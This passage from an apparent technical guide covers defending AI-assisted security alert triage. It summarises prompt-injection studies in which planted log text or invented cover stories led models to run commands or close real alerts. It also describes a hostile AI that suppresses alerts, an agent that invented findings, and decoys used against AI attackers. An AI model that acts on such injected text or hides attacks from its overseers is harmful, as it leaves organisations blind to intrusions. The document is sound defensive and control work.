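A better primary model may help more than a better filter. Shah also gave eight models the 32 attacks and the ability to run commands. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ran the planted command in 86.2 per cent of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. When Shah told the models to investigate but not fix anything, most stopped running the planted command entirely, though Llama still ran it in 30.0 per cent of trials. A model that recognises an attack can still act unsafely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected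 the injection in 72 per cent of trials, but in 19 per cent it ran a different risky command that it had come up with itself. Shah measured which commands the models ran, though, and a model that refuses to run a planted command might still believe a planted explanation that makes an attack look harmless.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested whether two recent Google models could be made to close alerts in a simulated company. Fixed phrases ordering the AI to treat an alert as harmless led the smaller model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, to close only one case and had no effect on Gemini 4.

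Canale then had another model act as an attacker who could retry. The model wrote text for the fields that an intruder controls and, if the alert stayed open, wrote a new version. Its only feedback was whether the alert had closed.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks in the test | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no injected text | 19 | 4 |
| Share of the rest closed at the first attempt | 22% | 17% |
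| Share of the rest closed after retries | 56% (up to eight attempts) | 17% (up to four attempts) |

The texts that deceived the model were cover stories. One said that the site's engineers had authorised a debugging program for an urgent repair, and another put a ticket number in the field for justifying an action. Telling the model to treat every field as data did not help, because the texts contained false information rather than instructions.

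With the cover stories, Gemini 4 closed about eight of the 28 attacks, up from four. These are small numbers from one researcher's simulation, and the attacker learned each verdict, which someone who can only send requests to a public website rarely does. But the result fits what Pasquini's team found with false diagnoses, and suggests that newer models have become much better at resisting orders than at doubting explanations.

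Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. Without defences, injected text succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time across three production models. This figure covers several aims, such as hiding activity and creating false alarms. Combining input filtering, firmer instructions and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4 per cent. They also split the injected text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time never received all of it, and this worked 76.4 per cent of the time. Koutidis's and Gazani's teams both built filters that check each alert separately. A security team should therefore screen the complete text after the software assembles it and before the model reads it.

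Cover stories need a different control. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support a harmless verdict. Ordinary software could then refuse to close an alert if the outsider supplied all the cited fields. In the web-shop example, the AI could not close the alert based only on a claim in the user-agent string. It would have to find the test in the organisation's schedule of approved tests, which visitors cannot edit. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works. It would fail against an insider who can edit the schedule, and a manipulated model could cite an irrelevant field from the server. Even so, it requires a cover story to have some support in the defender's own records, which text cleaning cannot do.

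### Why filtering can't be complete

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem that programmers know how to solve. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command.

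An LLM doesn't separate instructions from data, because it predicts each next piece of text from both together. Labels and training make the model less likely to follow an instruction in the data, but they can't rule it out. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction. Shah cites earlier research in which attackers who adapted to the defences they faced got past all eight.

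This argument rests on how present models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design that could separate the two. The problem may be larger for a SOC, though, because even a model that never obeyed text in a log would have to decide whether to believe it. Analysts face the same difficulty, but they can phone the engineer who supposedly approved the test.

David C therefore wants designers to rely mainly on ordinary software that limits what the AI can do, like the closed action list. He also repeats other writers' rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more rights than that person. This rule is awkward for automated triage because an anonymous visitor to a website has no right to close security alerts, so an AI that has just read his request shouldn't have that right either. The illustrative organisation breaks the rule up to 1,740 times a day, and so would any customer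 who lets a triage agent close alerts about public servers. Breaking it might be justified for routine alerts, but only if the organisation accepts that some attacks will get through. David C suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool for an organisation that can't tolerate that.

### Keeping the text away from the model that decides

A designer can keep the outsider's text away from the model that makes decisions instead of cleaning it. A simple version is the Reader that can answer only yes or no, which follows a design by Beurer-Kellner's team. A more elaborate design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

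CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program one instruction at a time. According to wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines*, the privileged model decides the order of the steps, and the interpreter enforces security rules on every value that passes through them. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of one alert to go to the owner of the machine:

1. The privileged model reads the analyst's request but not the alert. It writes a short program that fetches the alert, looks up the owner, has the summary written and sends it.
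2. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the alert and writes the summary.
3. The interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. The owner's address came from the device register, while the summary came partly from an outsider.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks its rules. If text from the alert had somehow supplied the recipient's address, it would refuse to send the message.

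The privileged model writes the program without seeing the outsider's text, so that text can't add a step to it. This is a much firmer barrier than a filter because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. In a SOC, it could stop a log line from causing an exclusion or sending records to an attacker.

This design helps less with the triage verdict. A triage program would have the quarantined model read the alert, then close the alert if the model answered "harmless". The interpreter would mark that answer as influenced by an outsider's text. If its rules forbade closing alerts based on such answers, nearly every alert would go to a person, and the organisation would lose the 300 hours a day it bought the AI to save. If the rules allowed it, an attacker's cover story could still get the alert closed. Even in the email example, the summary could leave out the attack.

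A compromise is to have the quarantined model fill in a form. For the web-shop request, the form might have one box for whether the text contains database commands and another for whether it claims that someone approved the request. The deciding model would then read two ticked boxes and the server's own fields. A stranger's claim of approval would look suspicious as a ticked box, but it might have persuaded the model in his own words. An attacker could still trick the quarantined model into ticking the wrong box. The form would also lose any odd detail its designers hadn't anticipated, and analysts often discover new attacks through such details.

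These designs also cost more to run and maintain, because each request needs at least two models and someone has to write the interpreter's rules. David C recommends both papers to designers, but there seem to be no published figures on how many organisations use such designs, and no account of a working SOC that runs its triage on CaMeL. For now, a team that adopts one can expect to build and test much of it alone.

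### How a filter can hide an attack

A filter sits between the alert and everyone who might act on it, so the filter itself can suppress an alert. In the system that Koutidis and colleagues built, blocked text gets a standard refusal and never reaches the primary AI. If the surrounding software treated that refusal as resolving the alert, an attacker could silence an alert by including text that the filter was sure to catch.

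A blocked alert must therefore go to a human. Gazani and colleagues write every block to a separate log that the SIEM monitors, and the SIEM raises a high-severity alert with the source address and the reason for the block. High severity is right because ordinary visitors have little reason to address the AI that reads a company's logs. The illustrative organisation also sends the analyst the original line, and it groups blocks from the same source, as it does with refusals.

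Masking and length caps can hide an attack from the AI without stopping it. In tests by Pandey and Bhujang, adding masking to the labels raised the success rate of direct orders in summaries from 5 to 15 per cent. They don't explain the rise, but perhaps an order to ignore the rules is itself a warning sign, and masking removed it. A cap can cut off the part of a request that contains the intrusion. The software should tell the AI when it has masked or shortened a field, and the rule against closing protected kinds of alerts could extend to any alert with a masked field. Detection rules should run on the full original line, so that cleaning the AI's copy can't prevent an alert from appearing.

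The filter reads hostile text, so it belongs on the team's list of components that an attacker could manipulate. It only needs permission to pass an alert on or flag it for a person. If it stops working, the 15-minute limit on missing verdicts still sends the waiting alerts to people.

### What screening costs

The table estimates how much machine time the illustrative organisation would need each day. The delays come from tests by Koutidis and colleagues, who ran everything on one high-end Apple computer. Their full filter took a median of 14.14 seconds, including the time the primary AI took to answer, and a single check that ended in a block took about half a second. The table uses both figures as averages, so the results are rough.

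| What the organisation screens each day | Time per item | Machine-hours | Machines needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 alerts, full filter | 14.14 seconds | 7.9 | 1, busy a third of the day |
| 10,000 search results, one check each | 0.5 seconds | 1.4 | The same machine |
| 50 million log lines, one check each | 0.5 seconds | 6,900 | About 290 |
| 50 million log lines, full filter | 14.14 seconds | 196,000 | About 8,200 |

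Screening the alerts is affordable, and 14 seconds per alert matters little when an alert may wait up to 15 minutes for a verdict. But if an attack sets off 600 alerts in an hour, one machine needs about 2.4 hours to screen them, so many will exceed the time limit and go to the analysts. Keeping up during such busy periods would take three machines.

Screening every log line with a model is impractical, and *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs* rejects running an LLM on each line for the same reason. Fixed rules can run on all 50 million lines, and the model can be limited to checking what the primary AI is about to read. Besides alerts, this includes the results of the AI's log searches during an investigation, which contain lines that never raised an alert and that no model has screened. The second row of the table assumes five such searches per alert.

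At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the filter would wrongly block two alerts a day, which would take an analyst 20 minutes in total to read. If real alerts set it off ten times as often as ordinary log lines did, it would block 20 a day, and reading them would take a little over three hours, about a tenth of the time the analysts already spend on escalated alerts. The organisation can probably manage that, but it should measure the rate on its own alerts before it lets the filter block anything. For the first few weeks, the filter can flag alerts without blocking them, and the AI can leave every flagged alert open for a person to review.

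## Keeping a record the AI cannot alter

Before the input filter cleans a log line, ordinary software copies the untouched line to a separate store. The team needs that copy whenever it doubts the AI's account of an alert. Other detection tools also depend on sound records. *NLLog* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that picks out unusual sessions in logs, and it assumes that the attacker has not disabled logging. That is risky if the organisation's own AI can change the logging settings.

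### A second copy from the source

On each machine, a small program called a forwarder collects new log lines. It should send every line to both the SIEM and the protected store. Copying lines from the SIEM to the store would be simpler, but anyone who could alter a line in the SIEM, including a compromised AI, could change it before it was copied. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have "no write access to logs".

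At the illustrative organisation, the rights in the store might look like this.

| Who or what | Rights in the protected store |
| --- | --- |
| Forwarders | Add new lines, but not read, change or delete any |
| All AI agents | None; they search the SIEM |
| Analysts | Read |
| Two administrators from outside the SOC | Change settings, but not shorten the retention period |
| Anyone at all | No deletion for 365 days |

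The store's administrators need a separate login system. If they log in through the company directory, an agent that can reset passwords could take over one of their accounts. The store's encryption keys also need to be controlled separately, because deleting a key makes every line unreadable without deleting the lines themselves.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers much of this in its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Control AU-9 tells organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and to alert named people when they detect any. NIST lists seven ways to strengthen it:

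- write the records to hardware that physically allows only one writing;
- store them on a separate physical system;
- protect them with cryptography, such as signed hashes;
- let only some of the privileged users manage logging;
- require two people to approve moving or deleting records;
- give some privileged users read-only access;
- store the records under a different operating system from the one they describe.

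NIST's latest update, in August 2025, did not change this control. Under it, a recordable disc qualifies as write-once, but a tape with a write-protection switch does not, because someone can flip the switch. A cloud provider's retention lock would not qualify either, since it is software that the provider controls. The lock is probably still good enough against a compromised AI, which has no rights on the provider's own systems.

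The catalogue does not require every organisation to use all seven. Open Security Architecture's copy lists separate storage and cryptographic protection under the High baseline, which is for systems whose failure would do the most damage. A team that meets only a lower baseline could therefore let an AI administer the machine that holds its logs. NIST is working on versions of its controls for AI, but *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, offers only an outline for predictive AI, and the versions for agents are still to come.

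Write-once storage also preserves mistakes. If an application accidentally logs a customer's password, the password stays in the store for a year, so the team has to change it and restrict who can read the logs.

### Recording what the AI did

The store should also hold a record of the AI's work. The software around the model has to make that record, because the AI's own account may be false, as when the university's agent invented a subdomain.

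| What to record | What captures it | What it helps the team find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact text the model received | The software that assembles the input | Whether injected text reached the model |
| The verdict and the fields it cites | The software that receives the answer | Which alerts to reopen |
| Each tool call, its result and any refusal | The software that runs the tools | What the agent looked at and tried to do |
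| Changes to rules, exclusions and permissions | The SIEM and the account system | What the team must undo |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the filter | The deployment settings and the vendor's reply | When the AI's behaviour could have changed |

Suppose the agent closes an alert and says it searched for the suspicious address and found no other connections. If the record of tool calls contains no such search, the explanation is false. Ordinary software can check this if the agent must cite the record number of each search it relies on. The agencies recommend similar cross-checks between agents' reports and system logs. The agent's written reasons are also worth keeping, but only as claims to be checked against the record.

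The record has to include the model's answers as well as its inputs, because a model may respond differently to the same text on another day. If the team later learns that a model version was easy to fool, it can use the record to find every alert that version closed.

A vendor's audit log may not contain enough for this. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* notes that Microsoft's main audit log holds only metadata about the use of its Copilot assistant, not the text of the prompts. In 2025, Microsoft closed a gap that had let Copilot use a file without the audit record naming it, according to *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) by Office 365 IT Pros, which tested the fix. Datadog Security Labs found that some changes to agents in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building them, did not produce the audit events that Microsoft had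 documented. A team should therefore make each kind of change itself, check that a record arrives in the store, and repeat the test after updates.

The agencies warn that long chains of reasoning produce very large logs with much repetition. For triage, the volume looks manageable. Even at a full megabyte per alert, 2,000 alerts would add 2 GB a day, or 2 per cent of the illustrative organisation's telemetry. Legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which one side can demand documents from the other, may be more awkward. Office 365 IT Pros reports a law firm's warning that if records show an AI consulted a file, the other side may ask for that file.

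### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Separate storage keeps the AI out, but the store's administrators, or an intruder who steals their accounts, could still alter a line. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that gives that number.

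In a chain, each hash depends on the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), m(i))

Here m(i) is log entry i, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the hash the store saves beside that entry. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a logging scheme built around such a chain.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy function and gives each entry a number. The function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0. An intruder then changes the second entry from "successful" to "failed", which changes its number from 52 to 20.

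| Entry | Its number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Failed administrator login | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2. Successful administrator login | 52, now 20 | 50 | 18 |
| 3. Exclusion added for the payroll server | 31 | 81 | 57 |
| 4. Alert closed as harmless | 77 | 44 | 76 |

If the intruder changes only the entry, anyone who recalculates the chain gets 18 where the store has saved 50. A more careful intruder also replaces the last three hashes with 18, 57 and 76. The chain is then perfectly consistent, and nothing inside the store shows that anything happened. The only way to catch him is to have kept the number 44 somewhere he can't reach. That number also exposes an intruder who deletes the fourth entry, since the remaining three still form a valid chain that ends in 81. (With the toy function, he could easily invent a false entry that brings the final hash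 back to 44. A real hash function makes that impractical.)

The latest hash must therefore go somewhere with different administrators, such as an account that the organisation's auditors control. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that an intruder would have to alter all the logs. They also mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the record. Sending a hash takes few resources, but someone who controls the store could alter the lines that arrive between hashes without being caught. If the illustrative organisation sends a hash every ten minutes, that is about 350,000 lines.

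Schneier and Kelsey were mainly concerned with machines that can't send their records immediately, such as a laptop on a train. In their scheme, the laptop seals each entry with a secret key, replaces the key with its own hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the laptop finds only the current key and can't recover earlier ones from it. He can delete earlier entries but can't forge replacements, so a trusted machine detects the loss when the laptop reconnects. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter later objected that outsiders can't verify logs made with shared secret keys, and that such schemes are vulnerable to certain attacks. Schneier and Kelsey say that a machine with a reliable connection should send each entry to the trusted machine at once. Most of a SOC's sources have such a connection, so forwarding will usually protect more than elaborate cryptography on the source.

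### Proving that one entry is among 50 million

Checking a chain takes a lot of work, because the checker needs every entry between the one in question and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, reduced this by arranging the hashes in a tree. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the idea with four records:

1. The software hashes each record, which gives four hashes.
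2. It hashes those in pairs, which gives one hash for records 1 and 2 and another for records 3 and 4.
3. It hashes these two together. The result, the top hash, depends on all four records.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the store sends the record, the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. An auditor who already holds the top hash computes the hashes upwards from record 3 and checks that the final one matches it. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. A log of one day's 50 million lines needs 26 hashes per proof, since 2 to the power of 26 is about 67 million, and a log of a year's 18 billion lines needs 35.

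For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach produced a 3,100-byte proof for any randomly chosen event, while a chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes. In 2009, their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, about three times the illustrative organisation's average of 580 lines a second.

The tree can also prove that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, so a dishonest store cannot rewrite old entries and publish a new top hash undetected. Crosby and Wallach also show how a store can use the tree to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else, which would help an organisation that has to erase personal data by a deadline.

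These methods work only if someone checks the log. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor, and note that whoever controls the store can safely tamper with the entries beneath a top hash if they know nobody will audit it. Whoever controls the store could also show different logs to different auditors, so the auditors have to compare the top hashes they receive. For a small team, a plain chain with an outside copy of the latest hash is probably enough. A day's log is 100 GB, and at an assumed 500 MB a second, one computer can recalculate the whole chain in a little over three minutes. Trees are more useful when outsiders need to check single entries without receiving the rest of the log.

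### Noticing records that never arrive

Neither a chain nor a tree can show that a record is missing if it never reached the store. The simplest remedy is for each source to number its records. If the store receives records 1,041, 1,042 and 1,045, two are missing. The software should wait a few minutes before raising an alarm, since records can arrive out of order, and it must recognise when a restart has reset the count to zero.

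Numbering doesn't reveal that a source has stopped, because no later line arrives to expose the gap. A silence test, such as the ten-minute timer on the illustrative organisation's important sources, detects this. To choose the time limit, a team needs to know how often a healthy source falls silent by chance. If events occur independently at a steady average rate, the probability of seeing none in a given period is e^−λ, where λ is the expected number of events. A source that averages 12 events an hour is silent for a given hour with probability e^−12, or about 6 in a million.

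With 1,000 such sources, checking each one at the end of every hour would produce about 54 false alarms a year. A one-hour timer that restarts after each event catches a silence sooner, but it tests every gap between events, and a source with 12 events an hour has about 105,000 gaps a year. Across the 1,000 sources, the timer would produce roughly 650 false alarms a year, or nearly two a day. That may still be acceptable, but it is 12 times as many as the hourly check would produce.

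Real sources are rarely this regular. One login can produce a dozen lines at once, followed by nothing for an hour. Suppose the source still averages 12 events an hour, but the events come in bursts, and only the bursts are independent of each other.

| Events in each burst | Bursts per hour | Chance of a silent hour | Silent hours in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 0.0006% | 0.05 |
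| 2 | 6 | 0.25% | 22 |
| 4 | 3 | 5% | 436 |
| 12 | 1 | 37% | 3,223 |

The average rate is the same in every row, but false alarms from a single source rise from one in about 19 years to nearly nine a day. Office hours have a similar effect, because a desktop computer that is busy all day may send nothing all night. A team that sets its limits from average rates will get so many false alarms that somebody will switch the test off.

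Heartbeats mostly solve the problem of telling a source that has stopped reporting from one that has nothing to report. A heartbeat is a short message that a source sends at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. If important sources send one every minute, ten minutes without a heartbeat is a clear sign of trouble, even if the source's ordinary events are irregular. For 100 sources, this adds 144,000 lines a day to the log, an increase of 0.3 per cent. When a network link fails, many heartbeats stop together, so the software should group the missing heartbeats into one alarm. Laptops are harder to monitor because people close them. When a laptop stops reporting, the software can check whether it is still sending network traffic. If it is, the laptop should be investigated.

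An intruder may also leave the heartbeat running and stop everything else. Including the latest line number in each heartbeat helps detect records that disappear in transit, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the source.

The store can fail too. NIST's catalogue includes a fallback for when the main logging system stops working, and allows it to cover only part of the normal records. The illustrative organisation's forwarders could keep unsent lines on the local disk. Its file server sends 500,000 lines a day at about 2 KB each, so a week of unsent lines would take up about 7 GB. Until those lines are sent, an intruder on the server can delete them.

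### False entries and unread ones

A sound store preserves false entries as faithfully as true ones. Schneier and Kelsey point out that once an attacker controls a machine, he can make it log anything, and no security measure can protect the entries it writes from then on. The cover stories that fooled triage models would also enter the store as genuine log lines with valid hashes. The store can still fix the time at which each claim arrived and keep it beside records from other sources. If a laptop's log shows no unusual activity overnight but the firewall recorded a large transfer from the same laptop, an investigator can see that one of them is wrong.

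The store also doesn't help with detection until someone examines it. NIST tells organisations to review their audit records regularly but lets them decide how often. Nobody can read 50 million lines a day, so ordinary detection rules running on the protected copy do most of the examining. People can concentrate on events that concern the store itself, such as refused deletions, changed settings, mismatched hashes and sources that have stopped sending records. These events should be rare enough that reviewing them takes only a few minutes a day. The alarms should go straight to a person, not through the primary AI.

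Without such checks, the store is useful only after the damage is done. For example, if an outsider reports an intrusion months later, the team can use a year of unaltered records to work out how the intruder got in and which other alerts the AI wrongly closed.

### What the second copy costs

At 100 GB a day, a year's copy comes to 36.5 TB before compression. Storage prices vary by provider and by how quickly the records must be available, so this estimate assumes $20 per terabyte per month. The monthly bill rises to $730 by the end of the first year, and the year's total is about $4,400. From the second year, old records expire as new ones arrive, so the bill stays at about $8,800 a year. If the logs compress to a fifth of their size, which is also an assumption, the yearly bill falls to about $1,750. Saving every hash in a tree would add roughly 3 per cent to the uncompressed size, and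 sending a second copy of each line takes an average of 9 megabits a second.

Some cheap storage services charge extra for reading, which could make a large investigation expensive. Running detection rules on the copy adds to the charge, because it means reading each new line at least once. The organisation can avoid most of that charge by keeping the latest month in faster storage. Staff time may cost as much as the storage. If the two outside administrators together spend two hours a week on the store, that is 104 hours a year, and they can't hand the work to the SOC's own administrators without giving up the separation.

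## Running a second detection path that does not depend on the AI

A team can run detection rules on the protected copy of its telemetry, which the primary AI can't alter. Those rules can form an independent detection path, meaning a route from telemetry to a human that works even if the primary AI is hostile. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend "multiple independent monitoring systems" that check agents' reports against system logs, but they don't define "independent". Systems that look separate often share a login or a supplier, or miss the same attacks.

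### What has to be separate

The checklist has six items, and a team can test each one directly. The answers in the last column are invented.

| What to separate | How to test it | At the illustrative organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data feed | Cut the SIEM's feed and check that alerts still arrive | The rules run on the protected copy |
| Credentials | Log in as the AI and try to change or mute the path | The AI's accounts have no rights there |
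| Administrators | List everyone who can change both paths | Two administrators from outside the SOC run it |
| Software supplier | Assume that everything from one supplier fails at once | The network monitor and the EDR sensor have different suppliers |
| Model | Follow one alert and look for a language model on its way | There is none |
| Route to a human | Switch off the ticket queue and see whether a phone still rings | A paging service calls the analyst on duty |

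One failed item can make the other five worthless. For example, if the path has its own feed, servers and administrators but sends its alerts as tickets to the queue the triage agent reads, the agent can close them like any others.

The supplier item guards against common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its EDR sensor for Windows. The sensor runs deep inside the operating system, so the fault crashed entire computers, about 8.5 million by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. A SOC that sent this sensor's alerts both to an AI and to a separate set of fixed rules would have lost both paths on every crashed machine.

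Nobody could overlook that outage. An update that left the sensor running but stopped it from recognising attacks would be worse for detection, because both paths would stop raising alerts while every screen looked normal.

The two detection paths can't be completely independent. Both rely partly on a laptop's own log for evidence of what happened on it, and an intruder who controls the laptop can falsify that log for both. At least one source should therefore be something the intruder doesn't control, such as a network monitor.

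### Detectors and reviewers

A detector reads the telemetry itself and reaches its own conclusion, while a reviewer reads only what the primary AI produced, such as its verdict and explanation. Vendors may describe either as a second check, but the two protect against different failures.

| Route to suppression | Detector | Reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong verdict | Catches it if its own rules cover the attack | Catches it only if the explanation looks wrong |
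| Summary that omits the attack | Raises its own alert with the original record | Can't tell what is missing |
| Change to rules, sensors or logs | Keeps working if its rules and feed are separate | Sees the change only if the AI mentions it |
| Overload or refusal | Keeps working | Can notice a missing verdict if it knows how many to expect |
| Telemetry that stops arriving | Needs a timer or another source | Sees nothing |

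A reviewer costs little to run and can catch careless mistakes, such as a verdict of "harmless" beside an explanation that describes an attack. The agencies recommend redundant agents that check each other's outputs, but they also warn that a compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms". A reviewer that sees only the agent's account is easy to deceive. That account may also quote the attacker's text and so pass it on to the reviewer.

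Giving the reviewer the original records lets it detect attacks, but only those that have already triggered an alert.

### Fixed rules and statistical detectors

The simplest detector is a fixed rule that pages a person when a severe event occurs, such as someone granting administrator rights to an account. Defenders can limit the rule to fields that their own software writes, so injected text cannot stop it from firing. Anyone can test it by making the change and checking that the page arrives.

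Fixed rules detect only what someone thought to write a rule for, and a product's standard rules may miss much. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had AI agents look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A team therefore has to test purchased rules as well as its own.

Statistical detectors can find activity that no rule describes, because they learn what normal and malicious records look like. Ndichu and colleagues tested their log detector, NLLog, on 2.65 million security alerts from eight staged attacks, with the alerts grouped into sessions by machine and time. It found 87 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 0.14 per cent of the harmless ones. When the researchers trained it on older sessions and tested it on newer ones, it found 90 per cent and wrongly flagged 0.9 per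 cent.

Both false-positive rates are small, but they lead to very different workloads. If the illustrative organisation had 10,000 sessions a day, the lower rate would produce 14 false alarms, which would take 2.3 hours to read, and the higher rate would produce 90, which would take 15 hours. In the test on newer sessions, 37 per cent were malicious, so nearly every alarm was correct. But if only one session in 10,000 were malicious, even the lower rate would give about 16 false alarms for every real one.

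NLLog needs about ten milliseconds per session on an ordinary processor. It uses a small language model only to turn sentences into numbers, so text in a log can shift a session's score but can't give the detector instructions. An attacker can still dilute the evidence by padding a session with ordinary events. NLLog also ignores the order of events and doesn't link events across machines, so it could miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and moves between machines using normal administration tools.

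### Decoys

Decoys can be accounts, files or keys, and any use of one is suspicious. Touching a decoy triggers an alert no matter what the intruder writes in a log field, so decoys are especially useful as a backup to an AI that can be fooled by false explanations.

Tracebit, which sells decoys, has published the largest tests of them against AI attackers. In its *Context Bombs* (2026), five models attacked a test account on Amazon's cloud with about 300 resources and ten deliberate attack routes. Each agent started with a key that gave it few rights. In some runs, the account also held a decoy password containing text meant to make the attacker's model refuse to continue. Agents became full administrators in 57 per cent of runs without the decoy and 5 per cent of runs with it.

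Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that the decoys raised alerts in all cases. Tracebit claims only that no agent in 152 runs completed a route of attack without setting off a decoy alert, and *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), a post on the company's blog, words it the same way. The comparison runs contained no decoys, so they can't have raised decoy alerts, and Tracebit does not state how many of the 152 runs had one. Only 15 per cent of the runs with a decoy completed a route, and Tracebit does not state how many of the others touched it. This is a good detection result for attacks that completed a route, but Tracebit was testing its own product in an account that it built.

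In an earlier Tracebit test of ten models over 951 runs, decoys warned the defender before the first critical action in 95.9 per cent of the runs that reached administrator rights (Brucato, 2026, *Webinar: AI Agents vs. Canaries*). The median warning came eight minutes before that action. The illustrative organisation lets an ordinary alert wait up to 15 minutes for a verdict, which is too long if the defender has only eight, so it sends decoy alerts straight to a phone.

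The agents in the 152-run test had instructions to explore the whole account, so they were likely to find a decoy. An insider who already knows where the payroll file is may never touch one. Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI attacker identified open-source honeypots, which are complete fake systems, in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions included clues and 19 per cent when they did not. A single fake password among real ones is probably harder to recognise, but it may still not fool every attacker.

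An attacking agent's suspicion can also help the defender. Tracebit found that telling agents to expect deception cut full compromises from 20 to 3 per cent. But the company reports that more capable models are harder to deceive. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), OpenAI's Astra reached an objective in eight of ten runs against nine kinds of trap at once, while Anthropic's Opus did so in three of ten. A SOC should therefore rely on decoys to raise the alarm, but not to delay the attacker.

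The decoy should probably also leave out text that makes a model refuse. The primary AI might read that text while investigating and refuse to continue, which would cause the failure the team is trying to prevent. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes decoys made of ordinary fake assets and a fake credential, with no hidden instructions, so they don't depend on how a particular model behaves. It also points out that few studies compare networks that have decoys with equally well-secured networks that have none.

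The primary AI should not have the list of decoys, since a manipulated agent could reveal the list or avoid the decoys. If the AI then uses a fake password that its work did not require, the decoy has detected strange behavior by the AI itself.

### Why two detectors often miss the same attack

Suppose the primary AI misses 10 per cent of attacks and a second detector also misses 10 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 1 per cent, but this is the share that both miss only if their misses are unrelated. In general, the probability that both miss an attack is:

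p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detectors' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 when the misses are unrelated and, if the miss rates are equal, 1 when both detectors always miss the same attacks. The product p₁p₂ is the chance that both miss an attack if their misses are unrelated. The remaining term is the covariance, which measures how much the misses tend to occur together. If both miss rates are 10 per cent, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 4.5 percentage points to the chance that both miss.

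| Correlation r | Both miss | Chance that the second misses an attack the first has missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5 between the two detectors' misses, the second detector catches fewer than half of the attacks that got past the first. The correlation also depends on which attacks the team tests. An attacker who can try methods on both detectors will choose one that both miss, so an estimate based on ordinary attacks will overstate how well the second detector works against that attacker.

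A hostile AI misses every attack that its controller wants to hide, so p₁ is 1. The square root in the formula is then zero, and the result is p₂ regardless of the correlation. The team can rely only on the second path to find these attacks.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as engineers had hoped. If they did, a majority vote among them would be far more reliable than any single program. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

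Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times the 127 or so expected from their separate failure rates if the failures had been unrelated. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared faults, and more than one programmer had overlooked the same special case in the geometry. About half of all the faults found involved two or more programs.

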